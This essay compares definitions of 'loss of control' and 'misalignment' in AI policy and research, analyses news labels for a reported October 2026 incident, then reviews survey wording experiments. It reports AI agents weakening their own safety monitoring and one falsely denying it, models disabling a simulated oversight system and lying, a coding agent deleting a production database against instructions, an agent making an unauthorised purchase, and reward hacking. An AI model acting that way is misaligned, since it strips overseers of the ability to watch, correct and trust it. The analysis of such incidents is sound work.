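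Experts also disagree about whether "loss of control" includes cases where no machine takes control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase about having no clear path back and includes people passively ceding control. The International AI Safety Report calls this "passive" loss of control and leaves it out of its main discussion. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the report's definition but counts growing dependence on AI as a kind of "accidental" loss of control. The label affects the response he proposes, which is a series of escalating measures ending with shutting down power grids if an AI resists control, and automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading if the loss is accidental.

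Companies divide the subject in still other ways. According to the survey of their safety frameworks by Chin and colleagues, xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of risk, alongside malicious use, and tests its models for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Google DeepMind discusses models that could undermine human control under the heading of misalignment. Meta focuses on failures in its own ability to understand and oversee its systems. The companies therefore use different terms for much the same danger, and even when they share a term, they test for different things under it.

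### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to get past these disagreements by looking at the disasters that researchers describe. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They then compared each scenario with the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of the four definitions and so counted as loss of control. Of these, 12 were specific enough for the researchers to estimate what they would cost.

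They rated the 12 on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale that assigns 0 to a cost of $1 and 100 to a cost of $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The line between "Deviation" and "Bounded loss of control" comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. That is about $1.4 billion after inflation, or 62 on the scale. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps with great effort. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

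Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, and the other four were Strict, all involving human extinction. None was a Deviation. Even the cheapest would cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold. In one Bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" normally refers to events above a certain size, and that no AI incident had reached that size when they wrote in 2025.

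Stix and colleagues apply their classification to two real cases. OpenAI's agent Operator was told only to find the cheapest option, but it bought it. A coding agent deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They classify both cases as Deviation rather than loss of control, because neither could plausibly have a significant impact on the EU market. A literal reader of the EU Code could call both loss of control, since people had failed to "reliably direct" an AI system.

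The taxonomy is useful, but the evidence that it reflects how people use the phrase "loss of control" is weak. The researchers say that most of the 130 works never mention the phrase, and they labelled the scenarios themselves by applying their four definitions. They also chose works about the implications of future AI, whose writers have little reason to describe a small event, such as a mistaken purchase, in detail. The absence of small events may therefore show only that nobody writes scenarios about them.

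The taxonomy's two dimensions, severity and persistence, are also effectively one, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. They reasoned that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. A model that copied itself onto computers around the world, proved impossible to remove and did little damage would be extremely persistent but not at all severe, and the taxonomy has no obvious place for it. Under the International AI Safety Report's basic definition, it would be a clear case of loss of control.

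Narrowing the definition of "loss of control" also has an emotive effect. Stix and colleagues report that in aviation the term can mean an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight path, which is close to what Apollo's taxonomy calls by the milder name "deviation". An AI company whose agent had just deleted a customer's database would surely prefer the milder name. Nothing suggests that Stix and colleagues meant to help such a company, and they warn that small incidents may be early signs of larger ones. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, urges policymakers to specify which degree of loss of control they mean, because confusing the degrees invites both overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones. This is good advice whether or not lawmakers adopt the taxonomy's three names.

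### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues widen the term "loss of control". They complain that writers on AI often discuss losing control without explaining what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and someone who wins a fair lottery was not in control of winning, because they could not do it reliably.

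On this account, control requires that a person or group can set and revise goals, and that they have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues, borrowing from cybernetics, call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the different parts of their system must be well enough aligned. Control can fail at any of these points, and it comes in degrees, so a company may lose control of one product while keeping control of its business.

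People can therefore lose control without an AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges still want to reach correct verdicts but can no longer examine everything submitted, even though no machine has taken over the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for such losses has existed "for a long time" and needs nothing close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Uuk and colleagues are more cautious, but the two papers barely conflict because Uuk and colleagues ask whether AI systems might escape human constraint, while Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still do what they set out to do.

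There is a good case that the new definition is a clarification rather than a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense. Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of something people care about, such as the food supply. Writers who fear a takeover often assume that the first leads to the second without explaining how, and the distinction makes this missing step visible. Chin and colleagues also state their definition openly and disclaim any wish to replace other uses of the phrase. Their definition fits ordinary English too, since people can lose control of their finances without anything rebelling against them.

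The case for calling this use of "loss of control" persuasive is that the phrase got its force from talk of AI takeover. Chin and colleagues observe that discussion of AI loss of control typically concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems. Their examples of AI weakening human control, however, include an airline chatbot that offered a discount against company policy. Anyone who feels the dread of a takeover about the chatbot is reacting to the phrase rather than to the discount. Chin and colleagues also state that they aim to redirect attention from what AI can do to what people want to keep doing. Another word was available, since they cite earlier writers who describe similar losses as human "disempowerment".

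Someone who reads the whole paper learns its new meaning of "loss of control" before reaching the claim that loss of control is old. Someone who meets that claim in a headline will assume the familiar meaning, and may be alarmed by the false belief that AI systems have been escaping for years. The new definition could also make the phrase less frightening, if people keep hearing it applied to chatbots and discounts.

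### The range of "misalignment"

The International AI Safety Report defines "misaligned" in two ways. In its summary of the risk, a misaligned system has goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. In the fuller discussion, it has a propensity for behavior that conflicts with those intentions. Anyone with the logs can observe behavior, but goals have to be inferred from it. The report gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. The chatbot was misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such output, but this doesn't establish that it had the goal of harming anyone.

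Reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is at the mild end of the range. In one experiment described in the report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a more serious case, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Hypothetical systems that resist shutdown or gather power to protect their goals are at the far end.

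The EU Code's list of ten worrying tendencies has separate entries for misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, unreliable performance and "power-seeking". Its glossary defines neither kind of misalignment. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and argue that either could cause a loss of control.

Researchers use "misalignment" for both the coin case and the power grab because, in both, training may have given a model a goal that its developers didn't intend. If so, the harmless cases are evidence about the dangerous ones. But the International AI Safety Report calls it unclear whether incidents like the chatbot's threats foreshadow anything worse. Using one word makes the connection sound more certain than it is, and a reader who learns that a model is "misaligned" can't tell whether the writer means a harmless case or a dangerous one.

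### The October 2026 monitoring incident

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, roughly, trying too hard to finish the task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

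Whether this was a loss of control depends on the document.

| Source | What it takes | The October incident |
|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | No definition, but reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Not reportable on this ground without an injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as Stix and colleagues quote it | Includes altering safety constraints without authorization | Yes, unless the instructions amounted to authorization |
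| European Commission, Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with significant market impact | Arguably the first part, but apparently not the second |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Great damage that is hard or impossible to contain | No, a Deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | People cannot set goals or reliably achieve them | Partly, since OpenAI's means of watching its agents failed |

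The news coverage used other labels, which give readers different impressions. "Weakened" implies that some monitoring remained, while "disabled" suggests that none did. ABC News used "disabled" in its headline and "weakened" in its description of the story. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) refers to guardrails instead of monitoring. Monitoring watches what an agent does, and guardrails usually restrict what it can do, so a reader of this headline may believe that the agents had freed themselves to act. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) hints at the reasoning involved, though the article reports that the cause remains unknown.

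Collins's headline also accuses AI agents of "lying". A false denial is normally a lie only if the speaker believes it to be untrue and makes it in order to mislead. The EU Code defines deception as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, whatever the speaker believes. One false answer would hardly meet that standard. SB 53 has a clause on models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's monitoring outside a test. The October agents were doing real work rather than being tested, but the denial came after the monitoring had been weakened, so it may not have been the means of weakening it. The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

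"Over-persistence" is a hypothesis about the cause. If it is right, the agents treated the monitoring as an obstacle and were not trying to escape supervision. The word is also flattering, because persistence is a virtue in an employee. "Benign" is more ambiguous, since it could mean that the agents had no hostile aim or that nothing bad resulted. A reader who takes it in the second sense may stop worrying about the monitoring system, which failed in either case. OpenAI offered the explanation only as a possibility, so a headline that dropped the "might" would misreport it as a finding.

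The gentle label is compatible with "misaligned". Under the International AI Safety Report's behavioral definition, the agents were misaligned if they behaved in ways nobody at OpenAI intended, whether the cause was persistence or something worse. Under the report's other definition, the answer depends on what the agents were pursuing, which is not yet known.

### Which changes of wording keep the referent

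If a date and a company already identify an event, changing its label, for example from "intrusion" to "attack", can change only what people learn about it. "Reduced its monitoring" is a fair substitute for "weakened its monitoring", and "gave a false answer" is a fair substitute for "falsely denied". Replacing "falsely denied" with "lied" adds a claim about what the agent believed, and replacing "monitoring" with "guardrails" gets a detail wrong, although both versions still refer to the same event.

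A document that defines a term could use almost any name for it. Stix and colleagues could have called Bounded loss of control "Category B", and the category would have covered the same eight scenarios but sounded much less menacing. An explicit definition offers the best chance of changing a term's emotive meaning without changing its descriptive meaning, but only while readers keep the definition in mind.

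When a document neither defines a term nor points to a particular event, readers must work out what is meant from the words alone, so a substitute can change the meaning. If California's legislature replaced "loss of control" in SB 53 with "operational failure", a court would ask a different question, and companies might have to report different accidents. "Unintended behavior" can replace "misalignment" under the International AI Safety Report's behavioral definition, but not under its definition in terms of goals. "Power-seeking" and "reward hacking" each cover only some kinds of misalignment. "Malfunction" is too broad for anyone who follows Stix and colleagues in allowing malfunctions that are not misalignment.

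The same phrase can refer to different things in different documents. If a politician takes "loss of control" from the International AI Safety Report and uses it in a debate on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, its meaning changes from a near-irreversible disaster to any agent disobeying an instruction. If a survey question uses the phrase without defining it, some respondents may think of a takeover and others of a faulty chatbot. Rewording the question may then change the answers by leading more people to think of the chatbot.

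## Experiments that change only the word: welfare and climate change

In a label swap, researchers give randomly chosen groups different words for the same thing and change nothing else. If the groups answer differently, the word must be the cause, though the answers alone don't show whether its emotive charge or its descriptive meaning is responsible. Social scientists have run label swaps most often on American welfare spending and on climate change. Replacing "welfare" moves opinion by more than 40 percentage points, but replacing "climate change" usually has very little effect.

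### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey is a poll of American adults run by NORC at the University of Chicago. Since 1973 its interviewers have asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of national problems. In 1984 they began randomly varying the wording, so that some people heard "welfare" and others heard "assistance to the poor". Rasinski (1989), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, reports that in 1985, 65.2% said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, but only 19.8% said so about welfare. In 1986 the figures were 62.8% and 23.1%.

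The gap persisted across the 15 rounds of the survey, with about 29,300 people, that Smith (2006) pooled in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*. On average, the share who said "too little" was 43.7 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor", and the gap was at least 38 points in every survey year. In the 2010 survey, according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, two-thirds still thought spending on assistance to the poor was too low.

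The same survey tests other pairs of wordings, and most of them make much less difference.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Average difference in the share saying "too little", 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
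| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

"Armaments" sounds grimmer than "national defense", but both refer to the same budget, and the answers differed by less than a point. The larger gaps mostly come from wordings that make different claims. Someone who hears "solving the problems of the big cities" can assume that the money will work, while "assistance to big cities" doesn't imply that it will. "Halting the rising crime rate" includes the claim that crime is rising. Its advantage over "law enforcement" shrank from 12.8 points in 1984 to 4.6 in 2004, and Smith suggests that people may have noticed crime falling in the 1990s. But he could not test this, and "law enforcement" may instead have become a more attractive phrase.

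Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987) gives the main explanation for the welfare gap. "Assistance to the poor" makes people think of those in need, while "welfare" makes them think of a government program that many believe wastes money and encourages idleness. In a series of election studies, respondents rated social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, and they rated "people on welfare" almost 20 degrees colder than "poor people".

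Smith found some support for this explanation in opinions about taxes. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high were less willing to spend more on welfare, but no less willing to spend more on assistance to the poor. The link disappeared in 1985, though Smith regards that year as an outlier because the link appeared in four of six surveys. He also tested the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race. Racial attitudes predicted opinions about welfare spending and assistance to the poor equally well, so they can't account for the gap between the two.

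Americans seem to have disliked a kind of program rather than the word "welfare" itself. Smith looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries, and none of them mentioned a negative connotation. Food stamps were no more popular, though their name mentions food and not welfare. In a 1982 University of Michigan survey, 19.3% wanted more spending on welfare and 14.5% wanted more on food stamps.

Rasinski argued more generally that rewording a question mainly changes what people take it to be about, and therefore which beliefs and feelings they draw on in answering. Many survey researchers had supposed instead that loaded wording persuades people with weak opinions, and so should mostly affect those with less education or unstable views. But in 1986 the welfare gap was still about 34 points among people who had been to college, compared with about 47 points among high school graduates. Rasinski acknowledged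 that nobody had yet demonstrated his explanation directly, and suggested asking people what they had been thinking about when they answered.

On this explanation, the welfare experiment changes more than the word. It could measure the emotive charge of "welfare" only if both phrases referred to the same programs, which *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* calls the programmatic equivalence assumption. A person who pictures cash payments to an able-bodied adult on hearing one phrase and a soup kitchen on hearing the other may give two different answers without being inconsistent or swayed by emotive language.

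In June 2024 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens whether particular groups, such as immigrants, students and homeless people, received too much or too little (*Government Welfare*, 2024). Half the sample read about government "welfare" and half about government "assistance", with the same recipients in both versions. YouGov found no significant difference between the two halves. Answers did vary widely by recipient, with 60% saying that homeless people didn't get enough but only 22% saying so of immigrants. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of a few points between the words, but it would easily have revealed one of 40. The result fits Smith's explanation but doesn't prove it, because YouGov used "assistance" rather than "assistance to the poor" and asked different questions.

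Some evidence points the other way. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash welfare program with one that had time limits and work requirements, which met some of the critics' complaints. Yet the gap grew from 39.6 points that year to 44.0 points in 1998. If people disliked the word only because of what they believed about the program, their dislike should have eased as the program changed. Perhaps most people knew little about the reform, but Stevenson's inertia of emotive meaning would produce the same figures. Part of the 43.7 points may therefore come from the word alone, though the survey can't show how much.

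### "Global warming" and "climate change"

*Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) recounts that in 2002 an adviser to President George W. Bush recommended the phrase "climate change" as "less frightening" than "global warming". The adviser was concerned with how people felt about the problem, but the best-known experiment on the two phrases measured whether people believed it was real.

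Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 members of an American online panel in the spring of 2009 whether the phenomenon had been happening, using one phrase or the other. Overall, 74.0% believed that "climate change" had been happening and 67.7% believed that "global warming" had. Republicans accounted for most of the difference: 60.2% believed in climate change and only 44.0% in global warming, while Democrats were at about 86% or 87% with either phrase. The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 points with "climate change". The panel was not representative of the country, so the size of these effects in the whole population is uncertain.

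The experiment changed more than the label. One group read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, and the other that it may have been "changing". Someone who thought that temperatures had fluctuated without rising could consistently accept the second statement and reject the first. Schuldt and colleagues also note that global warming is a rise in average surface temperature, whereas climate change covers any departure from long-term trends. They doubted that this distinction explained their result, because education made no difference to the effect. But people without a degree can also see that a blizzard looks like evidence against "warming" and not against "change", and Schuldt and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. They add that people associate "global warming" more strongly with human causes, which many conservatives doubted.

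They also searched the websites of 26 American think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", and 10 of the 14 liberal ones did the reverse. Most of the conservative think tanks were therefore not following the Bush adviser's recommendation to say "climate change", perhaps because "global warming" is easier to discredit.

He may still have been right about the feeling. In January 2014, the Center for Climate Change Communication (2014) ran a nationally representative American experiment and found that "global warming" was associated with stronger emotional engagement and more support for action than "climate change". According to a summary by Climate Access, a group that advises campaigners, "global warming" made people think of melting glaciers and flooding, whereas "climate change" made them think of weather and storms. This is compatible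 with the 2009 result, because a person can be more frightened by the idea of a warming planet and also less convinced that the planet is warming. The same change of wording can therefore look alarming or reassuring depending on whether the survey asks about belief or concern.

Later studies have not always found the effect on belief. In 2020, The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a replication in which the choice between the two phrases no longer seemed to matter. *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024) cited a review that found the differences between the parties' reactions to the two phrases had faded. Two decades of argument may have taught people on both sides that the phrases refer to the same dispute.

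### "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency"

In 2019 the Guardian decided to favor "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" because it found "climate change" too "passive and gentle". These newer phrases test emotive meaning better than "global warming" does, since they keep the word "climate" and add alarm. They still add a judgment, because calling something an emergency implies that people must act at once. But someone who hears "climate emergency" is unlikely to picture a different phenomenon from someone who hears "climate change".

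Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed more than 2,300 people versions of made-up Twitter news posts that were identical except for the phrase, according to the environmental news site Grist. The phrase had no effect on fear, hope, support for climate policies or intentions to take political action. However, "climate emergency" made the posts seem slightly less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did. Readers may have thought the writer was exaggerating, and so changed their opinion of the source rather than of the climate. Whether a post dealt with the effects of climate change or with responses to it had a more consistent influence than the phrase.

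*Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) reports a similar result from telephone interviews with 1,892 people in Taiwan. About half heard "climate change" throughout and half heard "climate crisis". Answers did not differ significantly on any of 13 questions about beliefs, worry, intentions and government priorities, and average worry was 4.05 with one phrase and 4.07 with the other. Some subgroups did differ; men who heard "climate crisis", for example, said they discussed the subject with friends less often. But Hung and Bayrak reported only eight significant differences in 130 comparisons (ten subgroups on 13 questions), and chance alone would produce six or seven at the usual threshold. The evidence for their warning of a "backlash" against the word "crisis" is therefore weak.

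The largest American experiment did find a difference, with stronger terms producing less concern. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. According to Grist, about 70% were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The stronger terms didn't make the problem seem more urgent, and support for climate policies varied less than concern did.

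Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest familiarity as an explanation. Nearly 90% of people knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only 33% recognized "climate justice", and people who didn't know a term were generally less concerned about the issue it described. This is plausible, but the last finding is a correlation, and people who care little about the climate are also less likely to have come across climate activists' vocabulary. Unlike the other two terms, "climate justice" refers to the unfair distribution of the harm, so its low score may reflect opinions about fairness as well as unfamiliarity with the phrase.

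Party mattered far more than wording. USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"* (2024) reports that 91% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "climate change". The Republican figure seems to conflict with the claim in The Conversation that majorities of both parties tend to be concerned about the problem under either familiar name.

Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, tested ten terms, including "global boiling" and "carbon pollution", on 6,132 people in two experiments. One covered 63 countries and the other only the United States. The choice of term made no difference to people's willingness to act, which was 74% in the international experiment and 57% in the American one. Young reports that in the American experiment the term used also had no effect on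 concern or on support for policies such as a carbon tax.

Young reports that before answering, everyone read the same definition of climate change, with only the term varied. Outside the experiment, "carbon emissions" refers to a cause of climate change and "global heating" to one aspect of it, but the definition told people what each term was meant to cover. With that meaning fixed, people gave the same answers for the calmest and the most dramatic terms.

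None of these experiments shows how years of exposure to a word would affect people. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), a report on the Feldman and Hart experiment, mentions that long-term use of "crisis" and "emergency" might build support for action or lead some audiences to disengage. A reader who ignores "emergency" in a single survey might respond differently to seeing it every day.

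### When a different word changes the answer

The largest effects occur when the new word makes people picture something else. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" suggest different programs and recipients, and the gap in support between them is very large. When YouGov named the recipients, or when Goldwert and colleagues defined the phenomenon, changing the word had no measurable effect. Most people who first meet a phrase such as "loss of control" in connection with AI have no settled picture of what it refers to, so they will construct one from the ordinary meanings of the words. Swapping such phrases without an explanation should therefore produce large differences in response, but much of the difference will come from the pictures. If the experimenter first defines the danger or describes one incident in detail, the differences should shrink, and any that remain would be better evidence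 that the words carry an emotive charge.

Familiarity should also matter. If Bruine de Bruin and colleagues are right that people are less concerned about a danger when they don't know its name, "misalignment" should arouse less concern than a plain description of the same problem, even if the word itself isn't soothing. The difference should fade as the word becomes common. "Rogue AI" would not have this problem because both words are familiar. Plainer wording may not change what people do, however. Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025), in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*, replaced technical climate terms with simpler ones. People understood some of the terms better, but their intentions to behave sustainably stayed the same.

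The party split over the term "global warming" arose after politicians and think tanks had argued about the climate for years. Most AI terms are too new to mark a speaker as belonging to one side, so swapping one for another should at first affect Democrats and Republicans similarly. That could change quickly if a phrase became associated with one party. Researchers would then see a partisan wording effect even though the phrase's definition had not changed, and an experiment from before the split would poorly predict the effect afterwards.

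Schuldt and colleagues suggest that the wording did not affect Democrats in 2009 partly because their beliefs were already firm. Opinions about AI risk are newer, and many people have probably never been asked about a particular AI danger before being surveyed on it. Wording should therefore affect their answers more than it affects answers about the climate today. The effect may not last, because another word could shift their views again.

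The welfare experiments limit this reasoning. Americans had argued about poverty and welfare for decades, yet college-educated people with settled political views still gave very different answers depending on which word the question used. Firm opinions seem to protect people from a change of wording only when they recognize that both words refer to the same thing. As people learn more about AI, it should matter less and less whether a report of a well-known incident says a system "went rogue" or "exceeded its instructions". But replacing "misalignment" with "loss of control" in a general question might keep changing answers, and better-informed people would have good reason to answer differently because the terms mean different things.

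## Experiments that change only the wording about AI

Few experiments have changed only the wording about AI, and most of those tested words for the technology or its behavior rather than words for its dangers. The closest to the vocabulary of risk is a 2024 study by the research organization Rethink Priorities of how people respond to the names and ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Some of the names refer to work on preventing disasters, including those that new technology might cause.

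### A name, its description, or both

Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group (690 people) saw only names, such as "existential risk reduction", another (696) saw only descriptions of what the names stand for, and the third (710) saw both. Everyone rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

Two of the names, "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", had identical descriptions. Each referred to a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "dangerous technological developments that place civilization at risk". In the group that saw names and descriptions together, anyone shown this description saw it under only one of the two names, chosen at random. This part of the study therefore changed the name while keeping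 the meaning the same.

The three groups make it possible to separate the effect of a name from the effect of what it names. Suppose, using invented figures, that a name alone scored 4.5, its description alone 5.3, and the two together 5.1. Adding the name to the description lowered the rating by 0.2 points, and adding the description to the name raised it by 0.6. A survey that compared only the name with the description would find a gap of 0.8 points, but could not show how much of it came from the sound of the name and how much from people not knowing what it meant.

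In the actual results, most names scored substantially lower alone than the descriptions did, with or without the names. The exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", which people liked about as much with no explanation. The researchers had included "positive action", a vague and agreeable phrase, for comparison. "Longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, did badly in all three groups. People disliked the idea even without its name, so a better name would probably not have made it popular.

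The low scores for names alone came mostly from people who chose the neutral answer. Rethink Priorities suggests that these people didn't know what the names meant, which is plausible because the exceptions are self-explanatory phrases. A low average can therefore reflect confusion rather than dislike. In a test of "misalignment", the share of neutral answers would help show whether the word reassures people or confuses them.

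Among the names alone, "global catastrophic risk reduction" came just below the two phrases about giving, and "existential security" scored significantly lower. This is odd if people were responding to how pleasant the words sound, since "catastrophic" is grim and "security" is comforting. Perhaps "existential" puzzled people, or perhaps people like a field more when it fights something that sounds terrible. If the second explanation is right, how much people like the field would be a poor measure of how frightening they find the danger, and a frightening name could even help. *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a second-hand account of an earlier Rethink test in which "global catastrophic risk" also beat "existential risk".

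Rethink Priorities warns against relying too heavily on these pilot studies. A different description of the same idea might have produced different ratings, the samples were large enough to detect only fairly large differences, and people who like an idea in the abstract may not go on to support it. In reply to a reader, the organization added that each person rated several items, so the ratings were partly comparisons between them. The comparison most relevant here, between two names for the same description, was also the smallest part of the study. At most about 355 people can have seen the description under each name, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) but not a smaller one. Rethink Priorities draws no conclusion about which name did better.

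### Human-like wording in explanations of AI

Critics of anthropomorphic language usually assume that it changes what people believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption experimentally in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took excerpts from three published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They wrote two versions of each set, one with anthropomorphic wording and one without, and tried to keep the substance the same.

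The researchers replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, so a model that "thinks about" a problem in one version "processes" it in the other. They also changed whether AI is the agent, as in "AI is crafting content", or a tool, as in "AI is being used to produce content". Where the human-like version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version says that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

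Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, leaving 815 of 900 responses. Of these, 718 came from people who had read one of the four edited sets.

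The remaining 97 read a text about the dangers of AI, with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on models that used blackmail in simulations. Hou and colleagues did not edit the language of these excerpts. They wanted to know whether a single reading session could change anyone's views. If it couldn't, finding no effect of wording would mean little.

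To measure the effect of the wording, they compared how much people's answers changed:

effect of wording = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

They judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means that the observed answers would be ten times as probable if the text had an effect as they would be if it had none, and a factor of 10 for no effect means the reverse. By convention, a factor above 10 in either direction is strong evidence, one above 3 is moderate, and anything weaker is inconclusive.

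When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the results on 12 of their 13 measures favored no effect of human-like wording, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The danger text made people more pessimistic about whether AI is good for society (Bayes factor for an effect about 147,000) and whether testing can make AI safe (about 37).

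The average changes show how different these results were. On each question, the scale is four points wide.

| Text | Readers | AI's impact on society is positive | Testing can make AI safe | People may lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
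| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

In the last column, concern about losing control fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophic risk. This happened because the questions changed. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people accept the stronger statements, whatever they have read.

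Hou and colleagues found the danger text's result on loss of control inconclusive, with a factor of 0.68. But they compared its readers' answers before and after reading, and the change in the questions was pushing those answers down. Comparing the groups with one another avoids this problem. All five started between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, readers of the danger text averaged 3.07, while the two groups who read about language models averaged 2.88 and 2.81, and those who read about recommendation systems averaged about 2.5. So the danger text probably left people more worried about losing control than the other texts did. The difference from the language model groups is small, and the researchers did not test it.

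The finding of no effect from wording is also less firm than it appears. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. On the five-point questions, Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be half a point, more than the 0.40 points by which the whole danger text shifted opinion about AI's impact on society. Their data are good evidence against effects of that size. They also repeated the analysis for each technology separately, assuming effects half as large. Under the original assumption, 17 of 26 comparisons had favored no effect. Under the smaller one, only five did, and none favored an effect. A small effect of wording therefore remains possible, though the measured difference in opinion about AI's impact on society was only a few hundredths of a point.

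For language models, the results on the question about losing control were also inconclusive. Readers of the human-like version were slightly more worried than readers of the plain one, by about a tenth of a point, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Participants also described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read the danger text described the chatbot in more human-like terms the second time. Hou and colleagues found little sign that the human-like versions of the other texts had this effect. Alarming stories about what AI systems do may spread anthropomorphic language more effectively than anthropomorphic texts do.

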